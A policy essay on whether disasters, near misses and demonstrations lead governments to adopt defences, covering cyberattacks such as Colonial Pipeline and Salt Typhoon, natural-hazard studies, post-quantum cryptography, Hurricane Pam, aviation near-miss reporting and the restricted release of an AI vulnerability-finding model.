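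President Biden signed an executive order on 12 May 2021, five days after Colonial discovered its attack, but officials had been drafting it since the SolarWinds breach. The order required federal agencies to encrypt their data and strengthen their logins within 180 days, and it began the process of setting security standards for the software they buy. A president can give agencies such orders without Congress, but can't use them to make private companies in general report attacks.

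In December 2021, Congress left a requirement for companies to report cyberattacks out of its annual defence bill because members could not agree on the details. It passed one in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law with the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, and says that fear of attacks linked to the war made it more urgent. The law passed ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, which was fairly quick for Congress, but companies didn't have to report anything until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had written a rule.

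Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it (law firm alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Many companies and trade groups wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations and fit better with other reporting rules. A lapse in the department's funding then delayed further meetings, and by July 2026 CISA was aiming to finish the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

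More than five and a half years after Russian spies showed how much the government could miss, the rule has still not taken effect. Once it does, companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most of them.

The Colonial Pipeline attack led to one response that took three weeks and another that was unfinished after five years, so the attack's severity can't explain the difference. Existing legal power probably explains much of it, though the tasks were not equally hard. TSA's directives covered roughly 100 critical pipeline systems, while CISA estimated that its rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations.

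### Large breaches that changed little law

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for the US government, disclosed a theft of records. It eventually found that the thieves had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The agency's inspector general had been reporting serious security weaknesses since 2007, and in 2014 had recommended that it consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid security authorisation.

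The breach did lead to some security improvements. The White House ordered a 30-day "sprint", during which the share of civilian agency staff using stronger logins rose from 42 to 72 per cent. Agencies could evidently have done this earlier. Congress passed a cybersecurity law in December, but it was mainly meant to encourage companies to share information about threats. Congress had been considering that idea for years, and it would probably not have prevented the theft.

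The Equifax breach had even less effect on the rules for protecting data. As with WannaCry, a fix had been available for about two months when the attackers got in. Equifax's chief executive left, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by federal agencies, states and consumers. Congress did not pass a national standard for protecting personal data. Members had proposed such laws for more than a decade, but kept disagreeing about whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Even without a new law, the consequences for Equifax may have frightened other companies into spending more on security.

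The third case came closer to producing a binding rule. By December 2024 American officials had found that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of nine large telephone companies. The group obtained records of calls by more than a million people and listened to some calls by senior political figures. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 law already required telephone companies to secure their networks, and proposed making them certify each year that they had a plan to do so. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling and the proposal by two votes to one. The majority argued that the ruling had misread the law and, much as pipeline companies had argued before 2021, that the companies were already improving their security voluntarily.

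### What separates the two groups

Four conditions might explain why some attacks lead to binding rules or large spending and others don't.

| Attack | Disruption people could see | Authority with power to act | Proposal ready | Culprit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Yes | Partly | Yes | North Korea, blamed months later | More than £250 million planned |
| Colonial Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Criminal group, named within days | Binding directives |
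| SolarWinds | No | Yes, over federal agencies | Partly | Russia | Executive order |
| Personnel office | No | Yes, over federal agencies | Partly | China suspected, not formally accused | Stronger logins |
| Equifax | No | Partly | Yes, but disputed | Unknown until 2020 | Settlement, free credit freezes |
| Salt Typhoon | No | Disputed | No | China | Ruling, later withdrawn |

Visible disruption is the factor that best fits which attacks led to new duties for private companies. TSA had held the power to regulate for years but did not use it until drivers were queuing for petrol. Spying and data theft can be just as serious, but victims often don't notice them, and companies that oppose a rule don't have to answer for a visible failure such as a fuel shortage. SolarWinds is an exception, probably because the order that followed it applied to government networks. A president faces less opposition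 when protecting those than when regulating private companies.

Legal power seems mainly to affect how quickly new rules follow. Having a proposal ready helps too, but the Equifax breach suggests that people also have to agree on it, as they largely did on the grid rules before 2003.

Identifying the attacker seems to matter least. The British government allocated its first £21 million before it had publicly blamed anyone for WannaCry, while American officials named China in the Salt Typhoon case and the rule still failed. Naming a foreign government may weaken the case for stronger defenses, because officials can respond with sanctions or indictments and companies can present themselves as victims. In 2020, prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military over the Equifax breach, but the charges did not make the company's records any safer.

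Six well-known attacks can't firmly establish this pattern, and the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare fits it badly. The company processed payments for much of American medicine. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks, and the thieves took data on about 190 million people. The health department already had the power to regulate, and in December 2024 it proposed much stricter security rules, but a year later it had not finished them, possibly because it was using the ordinary process, with months of public comment, whereas TSA had emergency powers. If so, the kind of power an agency has may matter as much as whether it can regulate at all.

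### When attacks become routine

Birkland defines focusing events partly by their rarity, and cyberattacks are not rare. People who have already received several letters about stolen data may feel little alarm at another. Each attack that society gets through can also make the next one look like an ordinary cost, to be covered by insurance and a year of free credit monitoring.

This conflicts with the simplest version of Jones and Baumgartner's model, in which yearly warnings of strength 3 add up until they pass a threshold of 10. If people instead grow used to the warnings, so that each counts for only 70 per cent as much as the one before, the total runs 3, 5.1, 6.57 and so on, approaching 10 but never passing it. No number of moderate attacks would be enough to pass the threshold, but a single attack of strength 11 would.

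American experience fits the second version somewhat better. By 2021 ransom attacks on hospitals, schools and city governments had become routine without leading to a general duty to report them. Yet people still reacted to the attack on Colonial Pipeline. If people do get used to attacks, they seem to get used to repeated harm of the same kind, and can still react to an attack that disrupts daily life in a new way.

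Growing used to attacks may also be partly sensible. People learn little about the risk from one more theft of a familiar kind, because they already know such thefts are common. But they would be wrong to infer that the worst attacks will also be moderate.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which means about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 if the share was the same then.

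It also means that only about one recorded flaw in 70 matters in this way, and defenders can't be sure in advance which one. The NHS had a small version of this problem. The National Audit Office notes that NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017. The ones about the weakness WannaCry exploited were easy to treat as routine. Still, the 2026 figures count warnings and don't measure how people respond to them. Showing that attention has dulled would require evidence that defenders fix dangerous flaws more slowly than they used to.

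In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The loss was roughly fifty times the estimated cost of WannaCry to the NHS and about four times the $1.5 billion stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, a theft the FBI also blamed on North Korea. By early December the main visible results were the FBI's accusation and Binance's investigation.

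Habituation could explain a muted response, since large cryptocurrency thefts have become familiar. The conditions that separated the earlier cases could also explain it, since the theft closed no hospitals or petrol stations and no single agency oversees an exchange that operates in many countries. Five weeks is also too short to judge the response. TSA acted within three weeks of the Colonial attack, but Birkland allows two years for an event to show its effect on the agenda.

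## How general the pattern is

The attacks of 2001, the 2003 blackout and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown are famous partly because new rules followed them. Researchers who start with disasters rather than with reforms, and include disasters that few people outside the area remember, find a much weaker connection between the two.

### Eighty-five countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that had suffered unusually bad floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards went on to improve their policies more than other countries. In 2005 governments had adopted a UN plan called the Hyogo Framework for Action, which listed 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning and public education. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments scored their own progress on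 each activity from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The study measured improvement as a country's average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011.

They measured natural hazards against each country's own past, because a flood that shocks one country may be ordinary in another. For 2007–2011, they divided each country's number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses by its long-run averages. If hazards usually cost a country $100 million a year but cost it $250 million a year in this period, its figure for losses would be 2.5. They repeated this with averages covering about 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The calculation used 10,976 events since 1970, most of them only to establish what was normal.

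Countries with figures above 1 generally improved slightly less than the rest, though they should have improved more if disasters led to reform. The average slope across the measures was −0.08, so a country whose hazards were twice as bad as usual reported 0.08 points less progress than one whose hazards were normal. Very few of the slopes were statistically significant, so the sensible conclusion is that there was no relationship, not that disasters make policy worse. Allowing for income, type of hazard and starting score made little difference.

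Canada lost 15 people to floods and storms, less than half its usual rate, and Australia lost 21, almost three times its usual rate. Neither country's score moved by more than 0.05. Yet about three-quarters of all the countries reported some progress, so their policies, or at least their opinions of them, were improving for some reason. The result fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that American counties with more damage got more relief but no more preparedness.

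Japan's score of zero for policy change, though, shows that the measure is a poor guide to binding law. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami killed almost 20,000 people and wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. According to *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* (Fra.Paleo, 2019), the country passed more than fifteen related laws within two months, mostly to speed up recovery. It then rapidly amended its basic law on disasters, which had barely changed for decades.

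Another problem is that Nohrstedt and colleagues compared hazards in 2007–2011 with changes up to 2015, so they would have missed slower reforms, such as the double hulls that took three decades. They could also have missed very fast reforms, because if a country had a disaster in 2007 and reformed in 2008, the reform would raise its starting score and make its later progress look smaller.

The design also can't separate one extreme shock from several moderately bad years, because it combines everything that happened in the period. The scores are noisy too, which can hide a real relationship. Many countries filed only some of the four reports, and the two that improved most, Swaziland and Chile, filed two each, so a single optimistic official could account for much of their improvement.

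Comparing countries also can't detect the effect of a disaster that prompts them all to act at once. Governments adopted the Hyogo Framework itself less than a month after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 220,000 people. The UN had already planned the conference where they adopted it, but the tsunami gave delegates a strong reason to agree.

The study is therefore good evidence that a run of bad years doesn't usually improve a country's policies. It is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which most people have in mind when they say societies act only after a disaster.

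### Longer records from single countries

Fra.Paleo identified 241 major disasters in Japan between 1946 and 2016, nearly all of which killed at least ten people, and compared their dates with those of about 100 new laws and amendments. He found no clear association. An earthquake that killed 3,769 people in 1948 and a typhoon that killed 1,269 in 1958 had no appreciable effect on the law, but a 1999 accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, which killed two workers, led to a new law on nuclear emergencies within months. Most legal changes came in bursts in the early 1960s, in 1995 after the Kobe earthquake, and after 2011.

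Fra.Paleo mainly compared timelines by eye, so he could have missed a moderate statistical link. But he also found that the median gap between major disasters was only about two months, so any safety law Japan passed had probably followed a recent disaster that somebody could credit for it. Government reports do match laws with disasters in this way, but when disasters are so frequent, these matches are very weak evidence that the disasters led to the laws.

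Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, studied Swiss flood policy from 1848 to 2020. They looked for floods of a size expected only once every 30 to 100 years or more. Each flood also had to either be nationally significant, meaning it affected at least five cantons at once, or cause over 500 million francs of damage in 2009 money. Thirteen floods qualified. Separately, they read the country's laws, regulations and strategies to find changes in the basic aim of flood policy. They then used process tracing, which follows the documented steps from a possible cause to its effect, to decide whether a flood had contributed to each change.

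They found three such changes, and linked each to a flood:

| Flood | Damage (francs, adjusted) | Deaths | Who already wanted change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 1.4 billion | 50 | Foresters, later joined by hydraulic engineers | National flood works and forest protection, by 1877 |
| 1987 | 1.3 billion | 8 | Environmental groups, experts and officials | More room for rivers, in a 1991 law |
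| 2005 | 2.8 billion | 6 | Four federal agencies | Warning systems and planning across different policy fields |

These were the three most damaging floods of the thirteen. If a flood's damage were unrelated to its influence, the chance of this match would be 1 in 286. However, the researchers knew the damage when they judged each flood's influence, so the match is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Deaths and the area affected did not distinguish the three from the others. Surprisingly, neither did attention in newspapers and parliament, which was high only after 2005. Glaus and colleagues suggest this is because the cantons and federal experts handle most Swiss flood policy.

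Damage alone was not enough to change policy. Each of the three floods also struck when an organised group already wanted a different policy. The Swiss Forestry Association had been blaming floods on deforestation before 1868, and the government had largely ignored it. By comparison, the 1978 flood caused 930 million francs of damage when environmental groups were already active, but a planning law passed the next year left out the flood measures they wanted. This pattern is close to what Kingdon would predict. Still, it is easier to identify an influential group after it has won, and the 2005 case is weak because officials had already issued guidelines for the new approach in 2001.

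The Swiss record also shows why famous cases mislead. Ten of the thirteen floods led to no change of policy. But all three changes that did occur followed a major flood, so someone who looked only at those changes would conclude that floods usually lead to reform. The first reform took nine years, longer than the period Nohrstedt and colleagues covered.

Malawi has a similar imbalance. Between 2015 and 2023, it declared eight states of disaster but adopted one major disaster policy and one major law. According to *Tracing the urbanisation of risk in Malawi* (Bauer, Titz and Manda, 2024), the government approved a draft of the law in 2019 but did not enact it in time, so it had to go through the approval process again and was stuck there until early 2023. Then Cyclone Freddy devastated the city of Blantyre, and the bill was amended, approved and enacted within a few weeks.

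The hurry affected the law's contents. The 2019 draft defined disaster risk as losses that could occur in the future, and it also defined disaster preparedness and mitigation. The final law dropped the last two definitions and described risk in terms of disasters. It included only 18 of the 61 requested amendments. Some of the people Bauer and colleagues interviewed called it rushed, though they preferred it to the 1991 law it replaced. Malawi got a law quickly because it had a draft ready, but the cyclone also seems to have made the law focus more on responding to disasters and less on preventing them.

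### How long the effect lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern usually rises and falls in what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and a few activists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved. Gradually they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged or bored, and eventually another problem replaces it. Downs thought the cycle left some lasting changes, because agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic stage often outlive it.

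Flood insurance provides one of the best measurements of this decline. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined American flood insurance records with records of 643 floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration between 1990 and 2007. In communities that a flood hit, policies per person rose by 8 per cent that year and were 9 per cent above their pre-flood level a year later. They then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from the old level. Even the peak was a modest increase, since if 10 households in every 100 had insurance before the flood, about 11 had it afterwards.

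Prices don't explain the rise, because the federal government sets the premiums and doesn't increase them after a flood. Nor do people seem to have been learning much about the risk, since most communities already had decades of flood records. For example, a resident who knew of five floods in fifty years would put the yearly risk at 10 per cent, and after one more flood at just under 12 per cent. A resident who remembered only the last ten years, with one flood in them, would go from 10 per cent to 18 per cent, then back down as the new flood receded into the past. Gallagher found that a model in which people forget past floods, or newcomers never learn of them, could produce the pattern in the data, while one in which people use the full record could not.

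He also found that people bought more insurance in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with ones that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it was no greater where the two places had similar flood histories. Television news apparently made people think about floods without telling them much about their own risk. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) confirms that owners soon drop their insurance, keeping new policies for a median of only two to four years.

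People may remember disasters for longer when choosing where to live. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded around the time of seven great floods between 1118 and 1845. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river than before. Over the next 25 years, they went back to building at roughly the old height. Fanta and colleagues think people took the danger less seriously as the eyewitnesses died.

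That is plausible, but the rise was even larger in the region they had chosen for comparison. They explain that the great floods probably affected much of Central Europe, so they had no clearly unflooded area to compare with. They also acknowledge that later settlers may have remembered the floods and decided living near water was worth the risk.

Spending on pandemic preparedness has followed a similar course since COVID-19. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress provided only a small part of it. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but it had almost no staff by early 2025. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. The reforms that DeLeo and colleagues had expected were small,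 and the government soon reversed some of them. Fading attention is only part of the explanation, because COVID-19 also made public health a partisan issue.

International efforts did somewhat better. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than three years after deciding to write one, but nobody can enforce it and the United States did not take part. The World Bank and the WHO estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding, but the fund governments created for this raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

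Fading attention matters more for some protections than for others. A tanker keeps its double hull, and a village on a hill stays there, even if everyone forgets why. Insurance, trained staff and speed limits for ships in icy water last only as long as people keep renewing or enforcing them. It therefore makes sense to use the short period of attention after a disaster for protections that are hard to undo, although mistakes will be hard to undo too.

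### Defences built before the disaster

One clear exception would disprove the claim that large defensive investment never happens without a disaster first. There are at least four possible exceptions, but in some of them a smaller event had focused attention on the threat.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention on the problem, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop using them almost entirely.

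The ozone "hole" was sudden news that anyone could understand, but it was not a disaster, since it had harmed few people, if any. It probably helped negotiators agree on the treaty's first limits, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Once the cause was known, the hole clearly helped to tighten the limits.

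Smaller events prompted asteroid surveys more directly. In 1989 astronomers discovered an asteroid a few hundred metres wide only after it had passed the Earth. Congress asked NASA to study the danger, and a 1992 report proposed a search, but little money followed. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. That week a House committee asked for a plan to find the large asteroids that come near the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of those over a kilometre wide within ten years, a goal it reached slightly late. The search went ahead although no asteroid had killed anyone, but it was also very cheap, at about $4 million a year for much of that time.

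The repair of old software before the year 2000 is the clearest exception. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on the problem, although it had caused only small failures until then, such as shop terminals rejecting cards that expired in 2000. Some of the money was probably wasted, because countries that did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, though they relied less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Even if the spending was excessive, it was not a response to a disaster.

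The fourth case is still under way. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with ones that should be hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

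A presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for federal systems to move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*. In June 2026 a White House memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, brought this forward, giving agencies 120 days to submit plans and until 31 December 2030 to remove as much of the risk as feasible. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out which standards to abandon and which to adopt.

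Two discoveries then added to the pressure. One of the AI company Anthropic's models found a new attack on mathematics related to some of the replacement encryption, and the company published it on 30 November. A panel of cryptographers judged that the attack did not break the new standards. The other discovery remains unpublished and concerns encryption already in use. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) reports that AI made this discovery too, and that it prompted the National Security Agency (NSA) to call on 2 December for a faster move to the replacement encryption.

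Officials tried to sound urgent without causing panic. The NSA and two other American bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" but still asked industry to upgrade quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day the standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its new standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called for urgent action. However, it kept its existing target of 1 January 2031 for the most important work (KBY Technologies, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*).

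The discoveries are warnings, because nobody has reported harm from them. They can't explain the earlier deadlines, which the government had set months before the discoveries. But some harm may already be happening unseen. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they may be able to read later. Defenses adopted only after a visible disaster would come too late to protect those messages.

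Rob DeLeo, who led the COVID-19 study, had earlier written a book about cases of this kind, *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), which covers pandemic influenza, nanotechnology and climate change. He argues that people who want action on a future problem have to rely on indicators, such as a growing number of infected birds, to show that harm is getting closer. Ozone measurements and progress in quantum computing could serve the same purpose. Four other features might also explain why governments acted early:

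| Case | Known date | Agreed measure | Affordable fix | Weak opposition | Smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | No | Yes | Yes, once substitutes were in sight | Only after DuPont changed sides | Ozone hole |
| Asteroids | No | Yes | Yes, very cheap | Yes | Close pass in 1989, comet in 1994 |
| Year 2000 | Yes | Yes | Costly, but cheaper than failure seemed | Yes | Only minor failures |
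| Post-quantum cryptography | No, but officials set one | Yes | Probably, over several years | Yes | Two discoveries in 2026, after the deadlines |

An agreed measure is the only feature that all four cases clearly share, though opposition had also weakened by the time governments acted. On encryption, for example, Kelley lists eight companies as supporting the NSA's advice, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Governments did not need to know when the threat would arrive. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says it is still uncertain when quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption.

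But these four cases are successes, and choosing them repeats the mistake of studying only famous disasters. Failed proposals may have had the same features. Before 2003, the proposal for mandatory grid rules had all of these features except a date, and Congress still didn't pass it. One difference is that the grid rules needed an act of Congress, whereas NASA could start a small survey with little new money.

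Even a known date may not be enough to prompt preparation. Some British hospitals were still using Windows XP when WannaCry struck, three years after Microsoft had stopped supporting it on a date announced long before. The computers kept working after support ended but became easier to attack, and a manager could reasonably hope that the attack would come later or hit somebody else. In the year 2000 case, faulty programs would fail on a particular day, and the managers who had ignored them would mostly still be in their jobs. The deadlines for post-quantum cryptography are more like the one for Windows XP, because an agency that misses the end of 2030 may notice no immediate difference.

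## Whether near misses and demonstrations can do the work of a disaster

Near misses are far more common than disasters, and they hurt few people. If governments and companies reliably learned from them, they could often build defences before a disaster. But people can take a near miss as evidence of either danger or safety, and in experiments they tend to find it reassuring.

### Two ways to describe a lucky escape

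Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. In one experiment, NASA staff, contractors and students judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed because of a flaw the checks might have caught, and some that the same flaw appeared but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although all three had made the same decisions.

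Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane by luck were also less willing to evacuate from the next one. Specialists in risk and natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that participants had information suggesting the risk was high, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain their choices.

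Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but did more to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The settings were a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these two kinds of near miss "resilient" and "vulnerable" respectively. Three Mile Island was both, since nuclear companies pointed to the backup systems that held, while their critics pointed to the fuel that melted.

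Presenting a near miss as alarming may do little more than cancel the reassurance people take from the escape. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley 2015) reports a later experiment in which people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about one with obvious signs of harm, or about none at all. Reading about the harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk. Across this line of research, people who hear about an alarming near miss take roughly as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. A campaigner who publicises a near miss therefore risks leaving the audience less worried than before.

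These choices were mostly about imagined situations, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the wasted trip had only a minor influence on whether they left again.

Some reassurance after a near miss can also be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner of a chemical plant doesn't know how often a tank will overfill or how reliable its emergency valve is. The owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tank overfills in 50 per cent of years, and a 90 per cent chance that it overfills in 2 per cent of years. The owner also thinks the valve is equally likely to have a failure rate of 50 per cent or 1 per cent. Then the tank overfills and the valve works.

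| Owner's estimate | Before the near miss | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tank overfills in a year | 6.8% | 37% |
| Chance that the valve fails when needed | 25.5% | 17% |
| Chance of a disaster in a year | 1.7% | 6.5% |

The owner should trust the valve more but still put the overall risk at nearly four times the earlier estimate, because overfilling now looks much more common. If the owner had already known exactly how often the tank overfills, the same event would have reduced the estimated risk by about a third. Near misses should therefore cause the most alarm when the danger is new. People on the Gulf Coast already know that hurricanes come, so they learn little from one that turns away, and it doesn't show that the next one will turn away too.

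### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans but turned aside at the last moment. The near miss alarmed emergency planners, but they had little money. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes what followed. The planners met in the autumn of 1999, and in August 2000 Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan for a direct hit. FEMA did not respond at the time. In 2001 a new FEMA director was surprised to learn there was no federal plan, and the agency hired a contractor that September. Progress was slow, partly because FEMA moved staff to homeland security. In March 2004 officials finally approved money for an exercise, on condition that the planners spend it by the end of September.

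In the exercise that July, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days working through a fictional Hurricane Pam, a slow Category 3 storm that flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. By early August they had a 120-page draft plan.

FEMA thought the original proposal for the exercise cost too much, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Officials later said that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. According to *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a hearing on the exercise by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the state also assumed that water would flow over the levees but that the levees would not break.

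FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Its former head of response, Eric Tolbert, said the turning point came when FEMA's director returned from Asia after the December 2004 tsunami "obsessed with catastrophic events". Tolbert told him that a large hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami had, and the director backed more planning. A near miss had prompted the work, but it took the tsunami to revive it.

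The next workshop was in late July 2005. Participants had finished planning how to distribute supplies but thought they had done less than 10 per cent of the transport planning. They knew that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own. Their timeline required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. The contractor delivered the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

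The exercise still helped. Rescue teams used its method of taking people to the nearest high ground, where others would collect them and take them to medical centres. They saved thousands of people this way, but there was often no transport onward, and some people waited days without food or water. The National Guard used lessons from Pam about storing and handing out supplies. Madhu Beriwal, who ran the contractor, said the unfinished plan had saved lives. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but state and local officials also defended the exercise, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), and the Senate investigators agreed that it had improved the response.

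Pam seems to have worked best where agencies already had the people and equipment and needed only a better idea of how to use them. It helped much less where someone had to sign a contract or find money. The organisers had decided early on to plan the emergency response rather than ways to reduce the damage, so even a finished plan would have left the levees as they were. By late August 2005 FEMA had committed just over $1.5 million to the project.

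The Hurricane Pam exercise is famous because Katrina followed it. American agencies run many exercises for disasters that have not happened, and hardly anyone checks afterward whether officials acted on the findings. Pam shows that a detailed rehearsal can fail to bring in even small amounts of funding, but one exercise can't show how often that happens.

### How aviation handles near misses

American aviation has outsiders examine near misses instead of leaving the people involved to interpret them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people who promptly report an accidental violation. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the most serious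 near misses as well as crashes.

This arrangement addresses several of the problems in the experiments. Analysts compare each near miss with thousands of others, so they have some idea how often that kind of mistake ends in a crash. They also have no reason to defend the crew's decisions. The FAA can change many procedures itself, without waiting for a policy window in Congress.

But the system was created only after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

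Recording near misses also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had this information but closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

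### Mythos

A demonstration can reveal a danger before there has been even a near miss. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Mythos but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected companies and other organisations access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair important software first. Within days, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve discussed the risk with the chief executives of large banks. The US government later responded with measures that included an executive order on 2 June and export controls on 12 June.

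Binding controls came about nine weeks after the announcement, slightly faster than TSA imposed protection rules on pipelines after the Colonial attack. This is good evidence that officials can act on a demonstration alone. But the executive branch could take both measures without a new law. Export controls are also limited, since they restrict who abroad can obtain a technology but don't repair vulnerable software at home.

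Mythos had advantages that many warnings lack. Software engineers could check the flaws it found, so nobody had to rely on a forecast. The warning also came from the company that built the model. The flaws were real, even though alarming claims about a product could also advertise it.

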